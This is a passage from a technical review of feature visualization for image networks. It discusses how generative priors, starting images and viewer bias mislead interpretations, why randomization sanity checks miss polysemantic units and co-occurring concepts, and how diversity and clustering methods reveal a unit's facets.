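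*Feature Visualization*, which makes the claim about causes, acknowledges that strong constraints give more realistic images but risk misleading correlations, while weak constraints avoid those correlations but give images less connected to real use. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) go further in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, calling it impossible to separate the network's contribution from that of a generative prior.

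Nguyen and colleagues report a unit for television screens whose generated images also show people on the screens, and they conclude that the unit detects people on television as well. It may, but the generator would also produce these images if it tended to fill screens with people.

A strong prior doesn't always add the objects that usually appear together, though. In the captioning experiment, a generator trained on photographs drew branches without any birds, although the requested sentence mentioned one. Nguyen and colleagues were also surprised that this generator could produce quite unnatural images, such as blurry ones, cut-up ones and ones with swapped color channels. A generator makes some images easier to reach than others, and it is hard to know beforehand whether a bare branch or a lone ball will be one of the easier ones.

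Fel and colleagues report that the older alternatives to learned priors, penalties and random shifts, fail on large modern classifiers. They propose a constraint that should carry much less information than a learned prior about which objects appear together. Any image can be decomposed into waves, each with a magnitude and a phase. The magnitudes record how much coarse and fine detail the image has, and the phases largely determine what a person recognizes in it. They fix the magnitudes at their average over many natural images and optimize only the phases. An average of magnitudes can hardly encode that dogs appear with balls, so a dog in such an image more probably comes from the network.

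A dog in the visualization can also come from the starting image. If the search starts from a photograph of a dog with a ball, the ball unit's gradient is zero with respect to the dog's pixels, so the dog remains unless a penalty or repeated blurring gradually removes it.

Mordvintsev and colleagues show that a starting photograph can strongly shape the result. When they enhanced whatever a layer detected in a photograph, horizons filled with towers and pagodas, and birds and insects appeared among leaves. They maximized a whole layer, so each photograph also influenced which of its many units grew stronger. The starting photograph should have a weaker effect when only one unit is maximized.

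This conflicts with the search for missing facets, which Nguyen started from averaged photographs. Most of the ball photographs include dogs, so starting from their average could make a dog appear in the result.

### A viewer who names the dog

Even when the search works correctly, the image may show both a ball and a dog, and someone has to decide which one to name. People tend to name animals before balls, branches or backgrounds. Fel and colleagues warn that unimportant elements in a visualization can contribute to confirmation bias, in which viewers find what they already expected. To counter this, they average the gradients over the whole search and fade out the parts of the image that the search hardly changed. For the ball unit, this would fade out a dog left over from the starting image, because the gradient at the dog's pixels is zero throughout.

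Programs that write feature descriptions make the same kind of mistake. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) had vision-language models describe sparse autoencoder features from the five images that activate each feature most. One feature was described as "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". When they instead activated that feature directly while the model was given a blank image, the description was of thin, intertwining branches with dark berries. They call the error in the first description contextual bias, and attribute it to elements that recur across the top images.

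To see how common this was, the researchers examined the 300 features on which the two methods disagreed most, many of which seemed to track backgrounds. When a heatmap marked the active region but left the rest of each image visible, the descriptions for one model, InternVL3, named an animal for 125 of the 300 features (41.7%). For the other model, Gemma 3, the paper reports a count of 125 but a share of 47.7%, which would be about 143 features, so the true count is probably one of those two. When masks hid everything outside the active region, the shares fell to 6.3% for InternVL3 and 7.7% for Gemma 3.

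These numbers don't estimate how often descriptions are wrong in general, because Ferrando and colleagues picked the features with the largest disagreement, and the 300 features may differ somewhat between heatmaps and masks. They also used Gemma 3 to sort the descriptions into animals and backgrounds. Still, a drop from over 40% to under 8% is hard to explain unless the visible animals were biasing the descriptions toward animals. Top images were still useful overall, since descriptions based on them did better than those from the blank image on most of the paper's measures.

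Hiding everything outside the active region is a good check only if the cause of the activation lies inside that region. In a vision transformer, a type of image network, attention mixes information from all parts of the image, so a feature can be active in one place because of something elsewhere. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a feature they call "Despair" whose highest activation lies on a patch of background floor. They traced the activation back to the input and found that it came mainly from spilled pills in another part of the picture, and that the feature was active only if there was also a frowning face. Showing only the floor would have hidden the pills, so the viewer would have seen nothing relevant.

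Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer of a CLIP encoder by hand and found that such displaced features were rare in the early layers but reached about 14% in layer 22. They acknowledge that this sorting is subjective. They also tested their tracing method by adding patches of a photograph to a blank image one at a time. The feature's activation recovered faster when they added the patches their method ranked highest than when they added the most active ones. An analyst who uses masks may therefore need to recheck a description from a late layer, even if the mask has removed every distracting animal.

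## Why both failures pass randomization tests

A randomization test checks whether an explanation depends on what a network has learned. The tester replaces the trained network with a randomized one, computes the explanation again and compares the two versions. The explanation passes if it changes, because one that stays the same can't have depended much on the training. Passing doesn't show that the explanation is right, since a picture that leaves out the cars, or that shows a dog beside the ball, also changes when the network is randomized.

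### Two tests for saliency maps

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes two randomization tests for saliency methods, which mark the pixels of one photograph that mattered most for a network's output. The paper shows that an edge detector, which uses no trained network, produces images strikingly similar to some popular saliency maps. Someone judging the maps by eye may therefore not notice that they have little to do with the network.

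Their model parameter randomization test replaces trained weights with random ones. There are three ways to do this:

- Randomize every layer at once.
- Randomize in cascade: start with the output layer, compute a new map, randomize the next layer down as well, and continue to the input. For Inception v3, a classifier of ImageNet photographs, this took 17 steps, each of which randomized a block of layers.
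- Randomize one layer at a time and keep all the others, to see which layers the map depends on.

An explanation method that works should give a different result when the model's weights change. For example, the gradient of the linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is $(w_1, w_2)$, so an explanation based on the gradient changes with the weights.

The data randomization test randomizes what the network learns from:

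1. Shuffle the labels of the training images, so that they no longer have anything to do with the images.
2. Train the same architecture on them until it gets more than 95% of the training images right. It can do so only by memorizing them, and on new images it does no better than guessing.
3. Compute maps for the same test images with this network and with one trained on the true labels, and compare them.

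Adebayo and colleagues point out that if a map of a CT scan stays the same after someone shuffles the diagnoses, the map can't have explained how the scan relates to the diagnosis. They ran this test with small networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

They compared maps with four measures. Two are Spearman correlations, which compare how two maps rank the pixels, once with the signs of the pixel values and once without. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares the means, variances and covariance of small patches. The last measure correlates histograms of gradients, which record the directions of edges. The weight test gave these results:

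| Method | How it produces the map | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel | The map changes |
| GradCAM | Weights the channels of the last convolutional layer by their gradients | The map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back | The map stays the same |
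| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM map by the guided backpropagation map | The map stays the same |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Multiply gradients by pixel values | The map looks similar, but its signs change |

By this standard the gradient and GradCAM pass, and the two guided methods fail. The last row is harder to judge. The outline of the bird in the test photograph is still visible after several blocks are randomized, because the pixel values themselves enter the map. The correlation without signs stays high, but the correlation with signs falls to zero almost as soon as the top layers are random. Another method, SmoothGrad, averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the photograph. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts it as a pass, although its map turns into a noisy edge detector instead of pure noise.

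Training on shuffled labels gave much the same results. The gradient and GradCAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as relevant. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake the integrated gradients of a network trained on random labels for a legitimate explanation.

Randomization tests can be interpreted in terms of invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that leave an explanation the same. Every method has some, and a method is unsuitable for a task if it is invariant to changes that matter for that task. Someone debugging a network, for example, can't use a map that ignores the weights. Passing the tests rules out two particular invariances but no others. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* accordingly describes the weight test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy.

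### Repeating the tests with feature visualizations

The procedure is easy to apply to feature visualization. We visualize the unit, randomize the network, visualize the unit again with the same settings, and compare the pictures. The search also runs on an untrained network. *Learning to See by Looking at Noise* (2021), which studies artificial images as training data, includes a dataset of feature visualizations from a ResNet-50 with random weights.

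The comparison needs more care than with saliency maps because a hidden unit's activation usually depends only on its own weights and the layers below it. If the weights are randomized layer by layer from the output down, the unit's picture can't change until its own layer is randomized, so unchanged pictures from earlier steps don't count against the method.

Pixel-by-pixel similarity is also less informative for feature visualizations than for saliency maps. Two saliency maps of one photograph share its layout, but two searches that start from different noise may put the same cat in different corners. The tester therefore has to know how much two runs on the trained unit differ before attributing a difference to the randomization. For the toy unit $\max(10c, 8v)$, where 40% of runs end at a car, one run shows a cat and the other a car in 48% of pairs. Such a pair would reveal the missing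 facet without a randomization test.

Retraining on shuffled labels will almost certainly change a hidden unit's picture, whatever the labels' effect. An output unit keeps its class name after retraining, but hidden unit 55 in one network needn't correspond to hidden unit 55 in another, even if both learned from the true labels. Passing this test therefore means very little for a hidden unit unless the tester also retrains on the true labels from a new random start and finds a smaller change.

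The nearest published run is in the appendix to *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which proposes a search that starts from a photograph $x_0$ and maximizes

$$f(x) - \lambda\,\|f_\ell(x) - f_\ell(x_0)\|$$

Here $f_\ell$ gives the activations of a layer, usually an early one, and $\lambda$ sets how closely the picture must match the photograph. The test used a photograph of a junco, a small bird, and the four classes that scored highest on it. With the trained network, the search changed the photograph toward the chosen kind of bird. As the cascade randomized more layers, the search first changed the photograph toward seemingly random targets and later stopped changing it.

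These were class outputs, however. Nobody seems to have published results from either test for a unit known to be polysemantic, or for a picture known to contain a co-occurring concept. The claim that both failures pass therefore rests on how the tests work, not on experimental results.

### Both toy units pass

Let $V(f)$ be the picture that the search produces for a unit $f$, and let $f_r$ be the unit after randomization. The result of either test depends only on how similar two pictures are:

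$$T = \mathrm{sim}\big(V(f),\ V(f_r)\big)$$

For the cat-and-car unit, the best run gives a picture of a cat. The randomized unit responds to some arbitrary pattern that is unlikely to look like a cat, so $T$ is low and the visualization passes. The unit $10c$, which responds only to cats, has the same picture and therefore the same $T$ for any given $f_r$. Neither test can distinguish the two units, because the tester never shows them a car.

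The visualization has an invariance, in Adebayo and colleagues' sense, that neither test checks. If someone removed the unit's response to cars and left everything else alone, $\max(10c, 8v)$ would become $10c$ and the best picture would stay the same. Randomization destroys both responses, and losing the response to cats is enough to change the picture. Adebayo and colleagues suggest investigating other transformations, and removing one response at a time would be a natural choice, but removing the response to cars requires already knowing that it exists.

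A picture that shows a correlated concept also passes, and in a sense it should, because the unit's response to that concept does come from training. The picture for the dumbbell unit $5a + 5b$ shows an arm and a dumbbell, and both disappear after randomization. The same would happen with $a + 9b$, so passing the test doesn't help the analyst decide whether the arm belongs in the unit's description.

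With top photographs, the test can seem to confirm the wrong description. Dogs have no effect on the toy ball unit, yet on average 8.1 of its top nine photographs contain one. Of the 100,000 photographs in the collection, 9,900 show a dog, so if the randomized unit's top photographs have nothing to do with balls or dogs, an average of 0.9 of its top nine will contain a dog. An analyst who believed the unit detected dogs may well be reassured by this drop. But the number with balls also drops, from nine to an average of 0.09, so the test doesn't show which description is right.

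*Feature Accentuation* gives a real example of a picture that depends on the network and still misleads. It started with a photograph of an iguana and altered it to maximize classes that the photograph inhibited, such as "school bus". The result contained shapes like a school bus, so an observer could wrongly conclude that the network had detected something like a bus in the iguana. Randomizing the network would presumably remove these shapes, so the picture would pass the randomization test.

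Randomization is more informative for testing whether training produced a certain property. Cadena and colleagues tested this for the variety of images that excite a unit by comparing VGG-19, an image classifier, with a copy that had random weights. In the trained network, a term that rewards differences between images increased the smallest distance between any two of them at least twofold, and sometimes 100-fold, while the unit lost no more than 10% of its activation. This wasn't possible in the random network, so the variety was learned. The comparison doesn't show whether a given set of images covers all of a unit's facets.

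### When the picture stays the same

The tests do flag cases where something other than the trained unit determines the picture. He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016), in *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, show how good such pictures can look. They reconstructed photographs by starting from noise and searching for an image that produced the same activations in a chosen layer. VGG-19 with random weights gave better reconstructions than the trained version. The random network's synthetic textures were almost indistinguishable from the trained network's, and its renderings of photographs in the style of famous paintings were comparable.

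These tasks don't maximize a unit, and a target image supplies much of the content, so the results don't transfer directly to activation maximization. The more general lesson that He and colleagues draw is that if an untrained network gives the same or a similar visualization, the visualization helps us understand the architecture, not the training.

In a feature visualization, a strong image prior can take the place of the target image. Suppose again that a generator makes a ball with a dog nine times as likely as a ball alone, and a dog alone 90 times as likely. For the trained ball unit, the ball with the dog has the highest score. Now suppose that the randomized unit responds equally to all three pictures. Only the prior is left, and the scores are:

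- ball alone: $\ln 1 = 0$
- ball with dog: $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$
- dog alone: $\ln 90 \approx 4.5$

After randomization, the picture changes from a ball with a dog to a dog alone. A tester who only checks whether the whole picture changed records a pass. Checking which objects remain shows that the dog survived, which is a reason to suspect that it comes from the generator's prior. This check requires no further experiments.

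An unchanged picture doesn't prove that the description it suggests is wrong, however. For a unit that does track dogs, $10d$, the best picture is a dog alone both before and after randomization. The picture fails the test because it hasn't changed, although "dogs" is exactly right. With a strong prior, the test can therefore pass a picture that suggests the wrong description and reject one that suggests the right one.

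The junco run shows the same effect, except that the penalty for moving away from the photograph takes the place of the generator's prior. If the analyst had been studying a unit for juncos, the pictures from the trained and the random network would both have shown one. The bird in the random network's picture came entirely from the photograph, and some of the bird in the trained network's picture must have come from there too.

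### Objections to the tests

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the original experiments made a similar mistake, because their choice of task confounds the results. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object. The map for a random network may highlight it because the architecture already responds to shapes, and a correct map for the trained network would highlight it too. The two maps would then agree through no fault of the saliency method.

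They express the objection as a causal graph. The task determines which network comes out of training and also which images the tester uses, so it influences the maps by two routes. To isolate the effect of the network, one has to hold the task fixed and average over several tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

$S$ is the saliency map for image $x$, $M_t$ is the network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is the random network. The original experiments used only natural tasks, for which the difference may be small even if the method works.

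Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which they knew what the map should show. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. A network fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both marked only the espresso for this network, but marked both halves for a random one. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed this one. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but conclude that this requirement may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

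Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, adds that a failed weight test may reflect only one combination of network, method and task, so it doesn't establish that the method is insensitive to weights in general. For feature visualization, the result can also depend on the generator and the unit, as the dog unit shows.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the way people use the scores. Part of the formula for SSIM is

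$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a constant, normally small. Two patches of independent noise have a covariance of zero, so the similarity is close to zero, and on this test that is an excellent score. A method that ignored the network and returned random noise would do extremely well. The same goes for feature visualizations without constraints, whose speckle differs from run to run.

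They also show that randomizing the upper layers preserves more of the network's behavior than one might expect. If a lower layer doesn't respond to part of an image, nothing above it can, whatever the weights. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. If one of two equally large groups of activations is at least ten times as strong as the other, their theorem implies that, under random weights, the chance that the weak group's contribution to the next neuron exceeds a positive contribution from the strong group is at most about 3%.

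Many modern networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of such a network, ResNet-34, its class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful explanation ought to stay similar too. A feature visualization could likewise stay the same because the unit still responds much as it did before, so the tester should check on ordinary photographs whether the randomization has changed the unit's activations.

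In a different kind of test, Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that a map marked as important and measured how quickly the class score fell. Guided backpropagation clearly outperformed the plain gradient, whereas randomization ranks them the other way round. They recommend using randomization only to check whether it changes an explanation at all, never to rank methods. This seems right, and it means that a very low similarity between two feature visualizations is no better evidence for the description than a moderately low one.

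### The path a visualization takes through the network

Geirhos and colleagues designed a check specifically for feature visualizations. They had shown that someone who can alter a network can make its visualizations misleading, and they wanted to know whether ordinary networks have a similar problem. They reasoned that if a visualization explains how a network recognizes cats, it should activate much the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do.

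They applied the check to class outputs of Inception-V1, because there the right answer is known: the "cat" output is supposed to respond to cats. For each layer they computed Spearman correlations between the activations that two images produce. Call the average correlation $w$ for two photographs of the same class, $b$ for two photographs of different classes, and $v$ for a visualization and photographs of its class. The score for the layer is then

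$$s = \frac{v - b}{w - b}$$

A score of 1 means the visualization resembles photographs of its class as much as those photographs resemble one another. A score of 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of another class do.

The score was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers. In many of these layers, photographs of cats were as similar to photographs of pizza or airplanes as to the visualization for "cat". The score rose only in the last third, and Geirhos and colleagues caution that similar activations there may have arisen along different paths. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation gave the same results.

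They consider differences in the earliest layers acceptable, since a visualization may well have unnatural colors and edges. But the middle layers respond to parts of objects, and a visualization should resemble photographs in those layers if it is meant to explain how the network handles them. They conclude that the visualizations they examined don't explain how the network handles photographs. The result is strong evidence that the network processes visualizations and photographs along different paths, but it covers only one visualization method and the class outputs of one network.

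A different search can do much better. *Feature Accentuation* repeated the comparison using Pearson correlations for 1,751 photographs from 50 classes. Ordinary visualizations again did poorly. Pictures that started from a photograph, with a penalty for moving away from it in an early layer, correlated with photographs of their class even more than those photographs did with one another. Without the penalty, the pictures drifted back toward ordinary visualizations.

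Geirhos and colleagues stress that passing is necessary but not sufficient for trust. They compare the check to an X-ray, which can reveal a fracture but can't rule out a disease that only a blood test would find. They note that photographs with very high activations would pass by definition, because the network processes them like any other photographs. The cat-and-car unit's top nine photographs would therefore pass, even though all nine show cats.

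An optimized picture of a cat could pass just as easily if the tester compares it with photographs of cats. A hidden unit has no class label, so the tester has to choose the photographs, and someone who believes the unit detects cat faces will choose cats. Suppose instead that the tester uses every photograph with an activation above 7, and that 20% of these show cats and 80% show cars. For simplicity, assume that two images of the same kind have a correlation of 1, that all other pairs have a correlation of 0, and that $b = 0$. Two of these photographs drawn at random then have an average correlation of $0.2^2 + 0.8^2 = 0.68$. The optimized picture has an average correlation of 0.2 with the photographs, so its score is $0.2/0.68 \approx 0.29$, which would rightly make the tester suspicious.

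But a picture of a car, which leaves out the cats, scores $0.8/0.68 \approx 1.18$. It scores higher than the photographs because it shows only the most common facet. The scores above the natural level in *Feature Accentuation* may have another cause, since those pictures started from many different photographs. Still, a picture can score very high while missing a facet, and even because it is missing one.

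The check may also give a higher score to images that include a co-occurring concept. Ninety percent of the photographs that activate the ball unit also show a dog, and the dog activates many other units in the middle layers. A picture of a ball with a dog will therefore resemble the typical photograph more than a picture of a ball alone does, and is likely to score higher, even though the dog has no effect on the ball unit.

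## Making several different visualizations of the same unit

An analyst who suspects that one visualization has missed a facet of a unit can generate several different ones. One method optimizes a batch of images together and rewards differences between them. Another sorts photographs from the dataset that activate the unit into groups, then starts one search from each group.

A joint search needs no photographs, so it can reveal responses to things missing from the available collection. A search from data is better when the analyst has a large collection and mainly wants to know what the unit does on similar images, because photographs tend to fall into natural groups. Running both is sensible for an important unit.

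### A term that rewards differences

*Feature Visualization* uses a joint search that maximizes the images' activations plus a diversity objective. To measure how alike two images are, it borrows the Gram matrix from style transfer, a technique that redraws a photograph in the style of a painting. Let $A_i(x,y)$ be the activation of channel $i$ at position $(x,y)$ in some layer. The entries of the Gram matrix are

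$$G_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} A_i(x,y)\,A_j(x,y)$$

The entry for channels $i$ and $j$ is large if both are strongly active at the same positions, and the diagonal entries measure how active each channel is overall. Because the sum runs over all positions, the matrix doesn't record where anything is. Moving a cat from one corner to another hardly changes it, so a batch gains almost nothing by showing the same cat in different places.

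The diversity term compares the matrices of all the images in the batch:

$$C = -\sum_a \sum_{b \neq a} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\cdot\mathrm{vec}(G_b)}{\|\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\|\ \|\mathrm{vec}(G_b)\|}$$

Here $\mathrm{vec}$ flattens a matrix into a list of numbers. The fraction is the cosine similarity of two lists, which is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they are orthogonal. The double sum counts each pair twice, so it has 72 terms for the 36 pairs in a batch of nine images.

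The ordinary visualization of unit 143 in GoogLeNet's layer mixed4a contains eyes and edges that all curve downward, so one might infer that the unit responds to the top of a dog's head. In the diverse batch, some images have no eyes and one has edges that curve upward, so *Feature Visualization* revises the description to the texture of fur. Photographs broadly confirm this, including one of a spoon whose texture and color are close enough to dog fur to activate the unit.

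The missing eyes corrected the description. If an image without eyes excites the unit strongly, the unit doesn't need eyes. The presence of something in a diverse image is much weaker evidence that the unit responds to it, because optimizing the images to differ can add things unrelated to the unit. *Feature Visualization* acknowledges this fault, giving stray eyes as an example, and adds that the images may differ in unnatural ways. For a unit that responds to balls, the batch showed several types of ball but did not separate soccer balls from golf or tennis balls as cleanly as a person would.

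### When a new background is cheaper than a car

The cat-and-car unit, $\max(10c, 8v)$, shows how irrelevant differences get into a batch. Suppose the layer used for the comparison has one channel each for cats, cars and grass, and these are active at different positions, so all entries off the diagonal are zero. In the order cat, car, grass, the diagonal is $(1,0,0)$ for a plain cat, $(1,0,1)$ for a cat on grass and $(0,1,0)$ for a car. The first two differ only in grass, which doesn't affect the unit.

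Now optimize two images together, with a penalty of $\lambda$ times their cosine similarity $s$:

$$f(x_1) + f(x_2) - \lambda s$$

| Pair of images | Sum of activations | Similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two plain cats | 20 | 1 | $20 - \lambda$ |
| A plain cat and a cat on grass | 20 | $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ | $20 - 0.71\lambda$ |
| A cat and a car | 18 | 0 | $18$ |

For any positive $\lambda$, two cats with different backgrounds score higher than two plain cats. The car appears only if $20 - 0.71\lambda$ is less than 18, so $\lambda$ must be above about 2.83. Below that, the pair differs only in a background that has no effect on the unit. If the layer had no channel for grass, the car would appear once $\lambda$ exceeded 2.

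Each additional feature that doesn't affect the unit makes this worse. A cat on grass and a cat on snow have a similarity of 0.5, which raises the threshold to 4. If each image has $k$ such features that the other lacks, the similarity is $1/(1+k)$ and the threshold is $2(1+k)$. A real layer may have hundreds of channels, many of which hardly affect the unit. A batch without a car is therefore weak evidence that the unit doesn't respond to cars.

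Even when the cat and the car have the highest score, the search may not find them. Suppose it has already drawn a plain cat and a cat on grass. Replacing a small amount $\delta$ of the second cat with car lowers the activation by $10\delta$ and the penalty by about $0.35\lambda\delta$, so this first step raises the score only if $\lambda$ is above about 28. The diversity term should therefore be active from the start, while the images are still faint. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on how strong the activations are, so a tiny change in a faint image can alter it a lot.

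### Keeping the closest pair apart

Cadena and colleagues designed their joint search for a subtler kind of variety. Their motivating example comes from the visual cortex, where a simple cell responds to stripes only if the light and dark bars are in the right places. A complex cell responds to stripes of the right width and angle wherever the bars fall. In a realistic model of a complex cell, the response varies slightly with the bars' position but stays above 80% of its maximum. Activation maximization finds only the position with the highest response, so the picture looks just like that of a simple cell.

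For a batch of images $x_1, \dots, x_n$, Cadena and colleagues maximize

$$\sum_i f(x_i) + \alpha \sum_i \log p(x_i) + \lambda \min_{i \neq j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

The middle term favors natural-looking images, using a network to estimate the probability $p$ of a given image. The distance $d$ is the Euclidean distance between two images' activations in the layer just before the unit. The last term depends only on the closest pair in the batch, so the search can raise it only by moving those two images apart.

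They chose the minimum distance because a high average distance doesn't guarantee variety. For a perfect complex cell, half the images could show one position of the bars and the other half the opposite position. The average distance would be as large as possible, but the batch would contain only two different pictures.

The sum of pairwise similarities in *Feature Visualization* has a similar weakness. For three images of a cat, one with no grass, one with some grass ($0.5$ on the diagonal) and one with full grass, the similarities add up to 2.55. Replacing the middle image with a copy of the full-grass image lowers the sum to 2.41, so the set with the duplicate scores better on the diversity term.

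To set $\lambda$, Cadena and colleagues tried eleven values, doubling from 0.02 to 20.48. For each unit they kept the largest value at which the average activation stayed above 80% of the maximum for the model cell, or 90% for image classifiers. On the model cell, a search without the diversity term put four of six images at the same peak. With $\lambda = 2$, the six images were evenly spaced over all positions of the bars, and with larger values they began to include patterns that excited the cell less.

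In early and middle layers of VGG-19, the method revealed one unit that responded to a dark grid on a lighter background, whatever the background's color and wherever the lines fell. Another responded only to a circle in the lower half of its field of view, but the circle's size and color could vary. ResNet-50, trained on the same photographs, had far fewer units like the first. A single visualization of each unit would not have shown this difference.

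The 90% threshold suits units that respond almost equally to every variant, but it can hide a weaker facet of a polysemantic unit. A cat image and a car image with activations of 10 and 8 average exactly 90% of the maximum. If the car image's activation were 7, the average would be 85%, and the threshold would exclude the setting that reveals the car. For such units, it is better to lower the threshold and look at each image's activation separately.

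Cadena and colleagues also advise optimizing a single neuron instead of a whole channel, because a channel's picture tends to repeat a pattern across the image. One of their units responds to a circular shape in the top right with rays toward the bottom left, but the picture for its channel looks like a field of edges.

### Starting from groups of photographs

Nguyen's algorithm takes its variety from photographs. For an output class, it uses all of the roughly 1,300 training images with that label. For a hidden unit, it uses the 1,000 images, or patches of images, that excite the unit most out of a validation set of 50,000. Nguyen then proceeds as follows:

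1. Record the activations that each image produces in one layer of the network. For an output class this is the last layer before the output, which gives 4,096 numbers. For a unit in a fully connected layer it is the unit's own layer, and for a convolutional unit it is all channels at the unit's position.
2. Reduce these numbers to 50 with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the images vary most.
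3. Place the images on a plane with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar images close together.
4. Divide the plane into ten clusters with $k$-means, which alternates between assigning each image to the nearest cluster center and moving each center to the middle of its images.
5. For each cluster, average the 15 images closest to the center, pixel by pixel.
6. Start activation maximization from each average.

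The average is a blurred picture with roughly the right colors and layout for one facet, and the search sharpens it. Nguyen also tried a single image and averages of 50, 100 and 200 images, and found that averaging 15 worked best.

The algorithm produced varied images for output classes. For "movie theater", it produced rows of seats indoors and the facade by day and by night. For "bow tie", it produced ties on a white background, on one or two people, and on cats. For "grocery store", it produced rows of fruit that the network classified with more confidence as "custard apple" or "fig" than as "grocery store". Many training photographs of grocery stores show little except fruit, so these images do reflect a facet of the class, but they also show that an image made for one unit may activate another unit more.

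Nguyen found no noticeable differences between the facets of hidden units in the first two convolutional layers. Small differences in rotation, pose and color appeared from the third layer on. In higher layers the facets differed in the number of objects and eventually in their type. Cadena and colleagues found a good deal of variety in early layers, although in a different network. Nguyen's result therefore doesn't prove that units in the first two layers have only one facet.

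The choice of photographs limits what this algorithm can find. In the toy collection of 100,000 photographs, 1,000 show a cat and 4,000 show a car. The top 2% are 2,000 photographs, half of them cats and half cars, so the clusters can include both. If 2,000 photographs showed a cat, the top 2% would contain no cars, and adding clusters would not reveal them. Using more than the top 2% would not reveal a facet that is missing from the whole collection.

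A good starting image also doesn't guarantee a good result, as Nguyen's searches for the turtle unit showed. The analyst should therefore look at the photographs in each cluster as well as the finished pictures. The number of pictures doesn't indicate how many facets the unit has, because $k$-means with $k = 10$ returns ten clusters even for a unit that responds only to cats.

### Steering the search toward a theme

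Some units respond to things that look nothing alike but share a subject. OpenAI describes a neuron in CLIP that responds to a spider, to the written word "spider" and to the comic character Spider-Man. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) introduced faceted feature visualization for such units, in which the analyst chooses the kind of picture in advance. The kinds include text, faces, logos, architecture, indoor scenes and nature.

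The analyst collects images of the theme and trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that distinguishes them from ordinary images by their activations in a lower layer. The search then maximizes

$$f(g(x)) + w^\top\big(g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

The function $g$ turns the image into the lower layer's activations, and $f$ turns those into the unit's activation. The probe's weights are $w$, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The second term rewards features that belong to the theme, but only to the extent that they also raise the unit's activation.

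For the cat-and-car unit, suppose the probe has a weight of $w$ for cars and zero for everything else. A pure car then scores $8 + 8w$ and a pure cat still scores 10, so the car scores higher once $w$ exceeds 0.25.

The gradient $\nabla f$ matters most when the theme doesn't affect the unit's activation. If a "dog" theme is applied to the ball unit, $10b$, the gradient for dogs is zero, so the second term adds nothing for a dog. With the simpler objective $f(g(x)) + w^\top g(x)$, any positive weight on dogs would put a dog in the picture. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that the version with the gradient gives far better pictures in practice, and suggests that the gradient filters out features that don't contribute to the unit's activation.

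Goh and colleagues found that the same filter dramatically improved the results of a diversity term, and the toy unit suggests why. Multiplying by the gradient removes the grass, so a plain cat and a cat on grass become identical and their score falls to $20 - \lambda$. The car then appears once $\lambda$ exceeds 2, as it would if the layer had no channel for grass.

They also give a rare estimate of how common polysemantic units are. In a sample of 50 neurons from CLIP's last convolutional layer, they judged 76% to be interpretable, 18% to be polysemantic with interpretable facets, and 6% to be uninterpretable so far. Because the sample is small, the true share of polysemantic neurons could be anywhere from about 7% to 29%. The estimate also depends on which facets they saw. A theme reveals a facet only if someone thinks to try that theme, and none of the themes listed above would lead an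 analyst to look for cars.

### Matching photographs instead of maximizing a unit

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) looks for an image whose activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of a set of reference photographs, instead of maximizing activation. For each channel, the program sorts the activations of the generated image and of each reference photograph by size, then averages the reference activations at each rank. It then moves the generated image's largest activation toward the largest average, its second largest toward the second largest, and so on.

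Suppose a channel has activations of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 at three positions, and the sorted averages are 0, 0.4 and 1. The targets for the three positions are 0, 1 and 0.4, and the mean squared error is 0.02. The search reduces this error over all channels and layers. An image full of repeated cat faces would have too many high activations, so the method discourages repetition unless the photographs have it too.

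To separate the facets of a polysemantic unit, *VITAL* applies $k$-means to 1,000 patches of photographs and uses 50 reference images for each visualization. The supplement shows four ResNet-50 channels for which Fel and colleagues' method had produced pictures that mixed unrelated concepts. *VITAL* produced separate pictures of a burrito and a dog's body for one channel; a mattress and a race car for another; an abacus and a bell pepper for a third; and a submarine, a lotion and a bulbul (a songbird) for the fourth.

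These pictures are easier to read than a blend, but they are only four examples, and the separation comes from the photographs. A picture that matches 50 photographs of burritos will look like a burrito, so it adds little independent evidence that the unit responds to burritos. The unit's activations on the photographs are better evidence.

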